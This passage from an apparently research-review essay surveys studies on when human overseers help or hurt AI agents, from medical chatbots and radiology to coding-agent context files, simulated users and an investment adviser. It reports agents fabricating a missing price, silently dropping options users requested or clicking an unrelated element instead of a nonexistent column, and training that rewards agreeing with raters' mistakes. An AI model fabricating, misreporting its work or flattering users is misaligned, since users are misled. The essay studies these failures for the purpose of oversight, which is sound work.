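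Giving the AI too little weight does the most damage when the AI and the radiologist disagree. Suppose the radiologist has three-to-one evidence for the disease, and the AI has nine-to-one evidence against it from another part of the image. Together they make the odds three to one against, so the probability of disease is 25%. If she treats the AI's evidence as only three to one, it cancels out her own, and she puts the probability at 50%.

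The framer could make the same mistakes as the agent. If they both mistake a deposit for income because they relied on the bank's label, their agreement should hardly reassure her.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. The experiment ran in the first five months of 2022, according to its registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), so the AI was an early one. But the errors are in the radiologists' reasoning, so a better AI would not remove them, and ignoring its advice would do more harm. Ignoring the advice probably also does more harm when the overseer is a non-expert, who has no years of training to fall back on.

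### Laypeople with a medical chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as though the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

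Three groups each had to consult one language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
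|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

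The control group, which had a web search, was better at naming a relevant condition than the people with a chatbot, even though the chatbot's model could name one almost every time. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded somewhat less than half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

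Averaged over the three models, the success rate at identifying conditions fell from 95% to about 69% during the conversation, when a person had to describe the symptoms, and to below 35% afterward, when that person gave a final answer.

Performance dropped in conversation partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that were read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

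The larger loss came from the advice that users dropped. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. They would have done almost as well by picking at random from the conditions mentioned. They seem to have been unable to tell good suggestions from bad ones, as one would expect of non-experts. Some users, however, steered the model away from a mistake, and one held back a symptom to test its suggestions.

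Only this failure to choose well resembles overriding an agent. A patient who is ill at home has to supply the symptoms, so the 95% is not a realistic baseline for the agent alone. The 69% is closer, although it favors the models because it includes cases where they mentioned wrong conditions alongside a right one. The gap is smaller for the level of care, where the models had to give a single answer. They averaged 56.3% alone, and the difference between Llama 3 alone and its users was not statistically significant.

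The trial's conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are about two years old. Nobody appears to have repeated it with human users and 2026 models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on these results. It argues that medical benchmarks skip the stage at which a doctor questions the patient about their history. In a classic study it cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. A newer model that asked better questions might therefore recover much of what users leave out. It is less clear whether users would then choose better among its suggestions. Simulated users can't settle this, because they scored far higher than human users in Bean and colleagues' own comparison.

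*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a newer system, ChatGPT Health, without human users, on 60 written cases based on 30 scenarios. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that the system advised too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of the cases that people could manage at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much of this is due to the model rather than the test format.

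In the ChatGPT Health test, the system's advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when a case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* gives an odds ratio of 11.7, with a wide interval from 3.7 to 36.6. A remark by someone with no medical knowledge can apparently mislead a model before it has given any advice that a user could reject.

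### When people know better

Human judgement can improve on a stronger AI only if people are right in some cases where the AI is wrong and someone can identify those cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing more than 420 laypeople with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from science and fact-finding to detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the laypeople's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

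In this part of the study, a rule chose between the human's and the AI's answer to each question based on how confident each was, so neither overruled the other. The best version of the rule scored 69.3%, only 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

Laypeople were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Together with the overall scores, this implies that the AI was right and laypeople wrong on about 28%. Laypeople who always overrode the AI with their own answer would therefore lose about three correct answers for every error they fixed. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence did little to identify the 8.9%.

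The researchers also tried helping participants with the questions the AI was least confident about by showing them its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. Nearly all the reliable improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly. On those it got wrong, participants' accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that people had learned to adopt good suggestions without getting much better at catching bad ones.

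Laypeople scored 83.3% on one set of questions about hidden agendas, slightly better than the AI's 81.7%. They were good at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. Most adults have had some practice at spotting people who want something from them, so they may have some expertise in this task.

*AI, Take the Wheel* followed 23 experienced quiz players over 24 matches with 16 AI agents, and people and AI together clearly beat either alone. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for an agent picked at random and 81.4% for the players' final answers. A team that copied a correct agent whenever at least one of its two agents was right would have scored 77.5%.

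The conditions were favourable because the players were experts and the writers had designed the questions so that human and AI strengths would complement each other. The teams also got better at picking the right agent when the two disagreed, with their success rate rising from 27.1% to 87.5% over the rounds. They did worst when one agent shared their mistake, failing to adopt the other agent's correct answer about 60% of the time. This looks much like the radiologists' double counting.

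On other questions, the agents could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points as well as its chance to answer. A team could mute an agent to prevent this. One question began with a description of a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily. Deciding to mute an agent is easier than deciding to override it, because the team needs only a rough idea of how often the agent is wrong, not a better answer.

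Experts also seem to have gained from overruling agents on longer tasks. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 competition that gave 29 teams, with 80 members in total, ten days for 17 data-science challenges, such as predicting hospital readmissions and detecting insurance fraud. The teams could use any AI tools. The researchers later ran AI systems on the same challenges without human help. Three agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 would have ranked 9th, 10th and 11th. On a scale where 1 means first place in every challenge, the best agent scored 0.51 and the best team 0.86.

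Several teams reported that accepting an agent's proposals uncritically had made their results worse. The agents often suggested elaborate data transformations that made predictions less accurate. Team members rejected these and used their knowledge of the field instead, for example by comparing patients' vital signs with normal ranges. Some teams started with fully autonomous agents but switched to directing the work themselves.

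This evidence comes from the teams' own accounts, and no team did the same work both with and without overruling its agent. The comparison with AI alone is also uneven. The agents had ten minutes per challenge, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions for each, and the organisers had built the data so that generic methods would do badly. The agents still easily beat the median team, which scored 0.156, though partly because a team got zero for any challenge it skipped.

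The teams in Luo and colleagues' competition could also test an override, an advantage most overseers lack. If a change made their predictions less accurate on data they had set aside, they could undo it. That may have mattered as much as their expertise. The framer has no such test for a deleted deduction, and an accountant often wouldn't either.

### Noticing errors

Overseers can't correct errors they haven't noticed, so designers try to make agents' work easier to inspect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested displays for Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In an initial study, 12 employees of a large technology firm asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up an estimate because it couldn't find the youth price. Three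 participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

For the final experiment, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one met, and the agent's assumptions. Each item linked to the evidence. Another 12 employees each judged eight finished tasks, half with the ordinary log of the agent's actions and half with the new display. Half of the results were wrong.

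Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new display, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display, so the improvement came from two fewer rejections of correct results. Participants' average confidence in the wrong results they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, though the size of that rise is very uncertain with so few people. The display's ticks may have contributed to it, because they marked every requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even if the log was wrong.

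These tasks required no specialist knowledge, and participants could redo the work themselves in a browser, yet they missed almost half of the errors. A non-expert who can't redo the work would probably miss more, and a neat list of ticks could persuade her even more.

Experts can also miss an AI's errors. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, reports a trial in which physicians classified recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Some classified each recording both before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, while others saw the recommendation first. According to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians took part, and the researchers reduced the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy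 fell from about 81% to about 58%.

If the 81% comes from the stage when the AI was 90% accurate, the physicians did about 9 points worse than they would have by accepting every recommendation. At the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, their 58% was far better than the AI's score but not much better than tossing a coin. With only two possible answers, anyone who realised the AI was always wrong could have got every answer right by choosing the opposite. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual display at that stage, which may explain some of the drop by making the task harder.

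Only six of the 48 physicians said unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help, though designers often propose this to reduce over-reliance. At the last stage, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. A slower decline might be even harder to notice, though it would do less damage at any one time.

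### Agents that work for hours

Apart from the data-science competition, these experiments used tasks that take minutes and mostly have one right answer. An agent that works for hours makes many decisions that depend on one another. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step is wrong. An overseer who spoils 1% of the correct steps has about a 40% chance of ruining the task. An agent that gets 1% of the steps wrong has the same chance of failing without an overseer, so catching its errors also helps more than it would on a short task. Experiments that score one answer at a time can't show whether the harm or the benefit is larger on long tasks.

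These experiments also show little about how an agent responds to being overruled. In most of them, the AI had finished before the person decided anything. An agent in the middle of a long task can check an objection, argue against it, or accept it and, if the objection is wrong, build the next hour's work on a mistake. In the competition, people directed agents over several days, but nobody measured what the same agents would have achieved in ten days without them.

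People supervising an agent in practice may also pay less attention than participants in the action-trace experiment, where half of the results were wrong and the participants' only job was to judge them. Someone supervising a good agent may see dozens of correct results before a bad one, and may be doing something else at the time. Most participants in the initial aquarium study wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work, and one said it was hard to go back and check anything they had missed.

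People's goals can also change during a long task. Some participants in that study added dishes to an order after seeing the menu. Another had asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, got five of the six, and decided five was enough. Both results would count as errors against an answer key. To find out whether an overseer's changes made a long task turn out worse, researchers would therefore have to ask the principal what she wanted by the end.

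## Benchmarks that vary what the agent is told

Experiments on overrides provide little evidence about the effects of instructions and procedures, but benchmarks can provide some. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the results. Researchers test the same agent on the same tasks, changing only the instructions or the user who gives them, and compare how often the agent succeeds.

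An agent's results vary from run to run, so it takes many runs to separate the effect of an instruction from chance. Researchers often use simulated users to make this affordable. Some tasks have no baseline in which the agent works alone. For example, an agent can't change a flight booking until somebody says which flight. Tests of those tasks instead compare users who explain themselves well with users who do so badly.

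This design shows how a bad instruction affects the agent. To find out how often people give bad instructions, researchers need records of real use, such as records of investors steering an AI adviser.

### Users who leave things out

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play the customer as either an expert or a non-expert. The expert understands the system and gives complete, precise answers. The non-expert is casual and vague, and is prompted to always leave something out and to share details only when the agent asks. Both characters have the same goal, such as changing an airline booking, so any difference in the results should come from how they ask.

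The agents handled 21 airline tasks, 25 retail tasks and 37 everyday tasks such as setting reminders. The researchers split each task into subgoals and measured progress as the share of subgoals the agent achieved. Each agent attempted each airline task 20 times with each character. These are the airline results:

| Agent's model | Average progress, expert user | Average progress, non-expert user | Tasks solved at least once in 20 tries, expert user | Tasks solved at least once in 20 tries, non-expert user |
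|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 67% | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 55% | 81% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 53% | 62% | 76% |
| Mistral Large | 54% | 51% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral Nemo | 67% | 36% | 86% | 38% |

A real customer gets one try, so average progress better reflects what she would experience. By that measure, GPT-5 did only slightly worse with the vague user, while Mistral Nemo lost almost half its progress. The last two columns are harder to interpret because one task is worth about five percentage points, so GPT-4.1's apparent improvement with the non-expert comes from a single extra task.

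The vague, non-expert user did slow the work down. The agents needed more exchanges to get the same facts. On a measure that rewards early progress, every model scored lower with the non-expert than with the expert in all three sets of tasks.

Subject experts can instruct an agent less effectively than vaguer non-experts. Chong and colleagues found cases in which the expert supplied every detail in the first message, which overloaded the agent, and it began to make things up. When the non-expert gave the same facts a few at a time, the agent handled them.

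The choice of user also changed which agent looked better. Mistral Nemo solved more airline tasks than GPT-4o mini with the expert, but half as many as GPT-4o mini with the non-expert. A company that tested both agents with its own engineers could therefore pick the wrong one for its customers. Greenwood and colleagues' mathematical model similarly implies that the best agent for a particular group of people may not be the one that scores highest without them.

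This test covers incomplete instructions, which a good agent can repair by asking. The non-expert never says anything false, insists on a bad method or overrules the agent. If the framer forgets to mention that one deposit was a loan, an agent that asks about unusually large deposits loses only a minute. Recovering is harder when she confidently says the loan was income, because the agent then has no obvious gap to ask about.

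### A plausible wrong diagnosis

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to that second case in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They took bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, and kept those that at least three of five language models had solved. Another model, which could see the correct repair, then wrote two or three sentences blaming the fault on something else. This false diagnosis had to sound professional and stay close to the relevant code. They added it to the bug report as though the user had offered a theory to help.

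The idea came from a real report about a function that scores predictions. The function ignored its list of categories, but the user wrote that its averages went wrong whenever the list included category 0. The agent accepted this explanation and added a special rule for category 0, which left the real fault in place.

To compare models fairly, Zhang and colleagues let one agent investigate each altered report and stopped it when it had gathered the information it needed. They gave the record of that investigation to each of the other models and asked for the next step. A language model then classified each step as following the false diagnosis, resisting it, or something in between.

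The false diagnosis misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often among the 11 models that completed the test, in 20% of cases, and a small Qwen model most often, in 49%. It misled GPT-4o in 35%. These figures also include some web-browsing tasks with faulty instructions. The average scores suggest that partial resistance earned half marks. If so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly resisted in about 41% of cases and often resisted only partially.

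These figures probably overstate how often the user's mistake would ruin the final result. The judge saw only the next step, and an agent that starts by following a false diagnosis can still run a test, see it fail and change course. The researchers also didn't report how often the same models would have gone wrong at that point without the false diagnosis. The judge agreed with human reviewers only about three-quarters of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

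The false diagnosis was also better written than most laypeople could manage, since whoever wrote it knew the right answer and was trying to mislead. A novice's guess, such as "maybe it's the internet", would give a coding agent little to follow. The results may therefore apply more to experienced users who are wrong than to complete novices. The framer is somewhere between the two on tax, because she knows terms such as "home-office deduction" well enough to state a false rule convincingly.

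Another part of the benchmark covers requests that cannot be carried out. In one case, the user asked for a list sorted by a column that did not exist, and one model clicked an unrelated element as if it were that column. In another, the user wanted six laptops with an option that the order form did not offer, and one model went ahead with the order without mentioning the option. Depending on the model, failures like these happened in 41% to 65% of such cases, more often than the false diagnosis succeeded. A person who doesn't know a system is especially likely to ask for something it can't do, and less likely to notice when the agent leaves it out without saying so.

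### Giving way to an objection

A user can also object after the agent has reached a correct answer. This differs slightly from putting a false theory in the request, because the agent already has its own answer to defend. But in both cases the result depends on whether the agent can tell a good reason from a bad one, and counting how often it backs down doesn't measure that.

In the override formula's example, the overseer reviews 1,000 decisions by an agent that is 90% accurate. She repairs 30 of its 100 errors and spoils 45 of its 900 correct decisions, for a net loss of 15. If she can only object, the result depends on which objections the agent accepts. If it accepts half of them at random, she repairs 15 errors and spoils about 22 correct decisions, which halves both the net loss and the number of errors she repairs. Rejecting more objections at random would shrink the loss further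 but would not produce a gain. If the agent instead accepts all 30 good objections and only a third of the 45 bad ones, she spoils 15 correct decisions, for a net gain of 15.

The false-diagnosis test measures only how an agent handles wrong diagnoses, since it contains no correct ones. A model that ignored everything users said about the causes of bugs would have scored perfectly, although it would be a worse assistant. A fuller test would mix true and false diagnoses and score the agent on both.

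Developers train models to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers as a guide, and this may make agents too ready to agree. If a rater prefers an answer that matches her own mistaken view, training rewards the model for adopting the mistake. The model can learn that agreement earns good ratings without learning when the rater is right. Non-experts' ratings are most prone to this problem because non-experts have the most trouble recognising a correct answer that contradicts them.

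Training an agent to comply makes its results depend more on the quality of its instructions. This helps when an expert names the right method, but it also means the agent will use the wrong method when a layperson names it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on chat has a related effect by encouraging models to fill gaps with plausible guesses, which suits open-ended conversation but causes trouble when the model acts on the guess.

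Developers can't solve this just by training agents to argue more. An agent that questioned every instruction would annoy users and sometimes override choices that were theirs to make. A coding agent should check which part of a program caused a fault even if the user has already named one, but it can't check in the same way whether the user wants a green button.

### Standing instructions for coding agents

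Many software developers now write standing procedures for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, placed in the project's folder. The file covers how the project works, which tools to use and how to run the tests. More than 60,000 public projects have one, and companies that sell coding agents recommend writing one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested whether these files help. It used four agents: Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, Codex running either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code running a Qwen model. Each agent attempted the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, first without a context file and then with one that a model had written.

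The projects in SWE-bench Lite have no context files written by their developers, so the researchers also built a benchmark of 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects that have such files. They tested agents on these tasks with no context file, with one written by a model, and with the developers' own. An agent succeeded if its changes to the code passed all the tests.

| Type of file | Tasks | Change in success, compared with no file | Probability of a difference at least this large by chance | Average change in cost |
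|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 87% | +20% |
| Model-written | 138 new tasks | −2% | 37% | +23% |
| Developer-written | 138 new tasks | +2.4% | 21% | about +19% |

None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant. With 138 tasks and four agents, a gain of 2.4 percentage points is about 13 extra successes in 552 attempts. The developers' files helped every agent except Claude Code, and they did significantly better than the model-written ones, so it may matter who writes the instructions.

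The files' effect on cost is much clearer. On the new tasks, the developers' files raised the average cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Code and from $0.38 to $0.54 for Codex with GPT-5.2. With these files, the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used about a fifth more text for its reasoning.

The records show that the agents acted on the files, but doing so mostly didn't make them more successful. When a file mentioned a Python tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it.

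Many files also described the project's layout, but these descriptions did not help agents find the right code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer to reach the relevant files, partly because it kept looking for a context file it had already received and then reread it.

Some of the extra work may still be worthwhile. A developer might ask for more testing because she has seen too many hidden faults, or for a particular style because other people have to maintain the code. Gloaguen and colleagues measured only whether the code passed its tests, which is little evidence about its style or security. They recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting developers' files to requirements the agent wouldn't find elsewhere in the project. All the tasks were in Python, which models handle well, so instructions might help more in a less common programming language.

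*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026), a smaller study, reached a similar result with newer models. It ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects. The agents had either no context file, the whole file from the start, or notes they could consult on demand. Each combination ran three times, which gave 288 scored runs.

| Agent | Success with no file | Success with the whole file | Success with notes to consult |
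|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These differences could easily be due to chance, but a study this small could also easily have missed a real effect. By Khatri's own calculation, a study with 17 tasks would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. The result is weak evidence that context files have no effect, though it is consistent with the larger study's result.

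The failed runs suggest why more instructions didn't help. In one, the agent needed to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that reacted only after a request had failed, a mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented. In the runs that came closest to passing, Khatri found that the agents usually lacked coding skill, not information that the file could have supplied.

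But a useful instruction can reduce waste. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per run with no file and 2.44 times with the whole file, and the work took about 23% less time with the file. Khatri noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and it rests on five tasks, so it needs a separate test. On another project, whose tests were faster, runs with context took slightly longer.

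Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which context files made agents faster and reduced the amount of text they produced. That conflicts with the ETH Zurich finding on costs. The effect probably depends on whether the file prevents a costly mistake or gives the agent more work.

In the context-file studies, the files wasted agents' effort more than they reduced success. Developers who knew their own projects wrote those files, and neither study tested a file written by a layperson. A layperson's file could do more damage because agents follow these instructions so closely. If the framer wrote a page of rules for her tax agent, the agent would probably follow it as closely as the coding agents followed theirs, and the result would depend on how many of her rules were wrong.

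### Methods that lower success

Prescribed methods can also lower success, as the cell-by-cell repairs in Han and colleagues' tax study seem to have done for Claude Opus 5.5. Chong and colleagues tried to improve their agents by adding the agents' common errors to their instructions, either as an unedited list or as notes that people had rewritten. The effects were mixed. One rewritten note was an instruction to check all the requirements before changing a flight and to ask the user if unsure.

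Most versions of the advice helped on everyday tasks, but on five difficult airline tasks, some helped and others hurt. With GPT-4.1 and the non-expert user, the unedited list lowered the score for early progress from 0.47 to 0.41, while the rewritten notes raised it to 0.55. Average progress rose slightly with both, so the unedited list seems to have slowed the agent's best runs more than it reduced the work completed. Five tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the example shows how advice about real errors can still hinder an agent.

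The rewritten notes prescribed a method and they helped, so a general warning against prescribing methods would be too strong. The people who wrote the notes had seen where the agents failed and could measure whether the new instructions worked. A non-expert usually has neither advantage and may copy a rule from a website or from her experience supervising a human bookkeeper.

### Choices a non-expert can make

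If laypeople give poor instructions, one remedy is to ask them for something easier. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this on people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. They evaluated the resulting requirements document, which is written before the site is built and describes what it should do.

The user begins with a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. The system divides the job into a tree, with broad subjects such as core functions and design at the top and small decisions at the ends of the branches. For each small decision in turn, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer that she doesn't care or doesn't know.

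After each decision, the system summarises what it has learned and revises the rest of the tree. If the user says that visitors should not need accounts, the system can drop later questions about passwords. When no decisions remain, it writes the requirements document from the answers.

The researchers tested the method on 37 cases based on real websites. A language model turned each site into a list of requirements, which stood for what the user really wanted. A second model played the user, and a third checked how many of those requirements the finished document met. The researchers compared the new method with free conversation and with coding tools that wrote the document from the opening request alone.

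| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The small-choice method did best with all three models. With Gemini, it scored 0.554, compared with 0.359 for free conversation, which is the paper's headline gain of 54%. With Claude, the gain over free conversation was only 9%, and the method beat the coding tool by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 37 cases.

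The overall scores also don't fit the scores for the five parts of each document. With GPT-5, the small-choice method beats free conversation by 0.167 overall but by no more than 0.128 in any single part, which is impossible if both overall scores weight the parts the same way. The Gemini figures have a similar problem. A simple average of the five parts would give a gain of about 31% for Gemini and about 18% for GPT-5. The method still scores higher with each model, but the 54% figure is doubtful.

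For two of the three models, free conversation with a simulated non-expert produced a worse document than no conversation at all, and the simple averages show the same pattern. Part of this apparent degradation may come from the coding tools, which ran the models with different software and prompts. A cleaner test would use the same software and opening request throughout and vary only the conversation.

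Better requirements seem to have led to better websites too. When an agent built complete sites from the documents, the share of requirements met, as scored by a model judge, rose from 0.338 with the no-conversation documents to 0.656 with those from the small-choice method. Human judges, who scored sites that ran successfully, also favoured the small-choice method.

The method probably works because it asks users about their goals and leaves most of the means to the agent. The option to say "I don't know" also matters, because it lets a person avoid overriding correct decisions she doesn't understand. A tax agent could likewise ask the framer whether she ever uses the spare room for anything except work, instead of whether she qualifies for the home-office deduction.

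Zhou and colleagues' simulated users had an advantage over real ones because they started with a complete description of the website they wanted. They had trouble expressing it, but they could always recognise the right option. A person starting a business may not know what she wants until she has seen a few versions. The score also measures agreement with the user's wishes, so if she wants something unwise, the method will specify it more faithfully.

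Another risk is that the system leaves a good option out of its questions, which a non-expert is unlikely to notice. Long question trees also take time and patience. In the tests, documents improved as the user answered more questions, but the user was simulated. A real user might get bored and start choosing the first option every time.

### Simulated users and real people

Much of this evidence depends on how well a language model can imitate a person, and *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the imitation was poor. The researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete customer-service tasks, such as returning an order, from the benchmark τ-bench. The agent helping them ran on GPT-4o throughout.

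The choice of model for the simulated user affected the results even before any people took part. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This difference of almost nine points is larger than many that benchmarks report between agents. The choice of model also mattered when Chong and colleagues used GPT-5 to simulate their non-expert. The gap between expert and non-expert shrank, apparently because the stronger model was worse at playing someone who doesn't know what to say.

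To compare simulated users with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks at six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The average success rate in those runs was 50% by design, and with people in the United States it was 45.2%. At individual difficulty levels, the two rates differed by about 15 percentage points on average. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

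Chance explains some of the first gap. An agent that failed a task five times in a row might have succeeded in a few more runs with the same simulated user. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, because chance would tend to move that group's success rate only slightly towards the average.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its predictions were off by about 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among the younger adults in the study, they were also off by 19 points for participants in India. The simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions, which may have made them easier for the agent to help. With real people, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American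 Vernacular English. The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%.

Seshadri and colleagues did not compare experts with non-experts, so their results can't be used to correct the scores for Chong and colleagues' vague customer. A real non-expert might cause more trouble than that customer by confidently stating wrong facts, or less because most people don't deliberately withhold what an agent needs. In the trial of laypeople using medical chatbots, simulated users did far better than the people they stood for, but there is no reason to expect an airline booking simulation to be off in the same direction or by the same amount.

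The participants in the retail study also followed written instructions for each task, and none of them were returning their own purchases. People with their own money at stake might check the agent's answers more carefully, or they might argue for longer when the agent was right.

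## Records from working systems

Investors who use an AI adviser have their own money at stake, and the firm that runs it can record what they type. Moss, Wegner and Zechman (May 2026) obtained such records from an investment adviser registered with the US market regulator. The investment writer Larry Swedroe describes their results in *AI Meets DIY*. Customers asked a tool built on OpenAI's ChatGPT models for a portfolio, requested changes and decided whether to buy. In 3,141 conversations between February and June 2024, the tool recommended 4,535 portfolios, of which customers bought about one in ten.

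Records from working systems show how people interfere when no researcher has set them a task. But people decide how much to interfere, and those who interfere a lot may differ in other ways from those who don't, so it takes some care to work out what the interference caused.

### Investors steering an AI adviser

Moss and colleagues judged the portfolios by their Sharpe ratio, which measures how much an investor earns for the risk she takes. It is the portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Suppose a savings account pays 4%. A portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of (8 − 4)/10, or 0.4. A portfolio with the same return but larger swings, and so a standard deviation of 16%, has a ratio of 0.25.

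Each additional message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio over the two quarters after a recommendation, and naming a particular stock was associated with a 9.5% lower ratio. A ratio of 0.4 would become about 0.39 with one more message, or about 0.36 with a stock named. Ten more messages would bring it to about 0.32 if the effect compounds, but few conversations can have been that long, since the 16,578 message records average about five per conversation. The portfolios' returns were no lower, so the whole decline came from higher risk.

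The same thing happened within conversations. When the tool recommended several portfolios in turn, the last one consistently did worse than the first.

Moss and colleagues trace the decline to three habits. Investors steered the tool towards stocks that had recently gone up, settled on fewer stocks, and pushed for favourites without information that justified the added risk. Holding fewer stocks raises risk because one company's bad news is less likely to be offset by another's good news. Suppose every stock has a standard deviation of 30% and any two have a correlation of 0.3. An equal mix of 17 stocks, about the average in these portfolios, has a standard deviation of 17.5%, compared with 18.2% for ten stocks. If the expected return stays the same, dropping seven stocks lowers the Sharpe ratio by about 4%, which an investor would hardly notice. That is roughly the decline that went with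 two extra messages.

Investors also seem to have chosen badly among the portfolios on offer. The ones they bought had lower Sharpe ratios than the ones they passed over, again because they carried more risk without higher returns. Purchases were also associated with three factors that don't indicate whether a portfolio is good. The odds that an investor would buy were 61.6% higher if the conversation ended while the market was open, 43.2% higher if the AI's tone was positive rather than neutral, and 35.5% higher if the investor had named a stock. For a portfolio with a 10% chance of being bought, each factor alone would raise that chance to about 15%, 14% and 13%, respectively.

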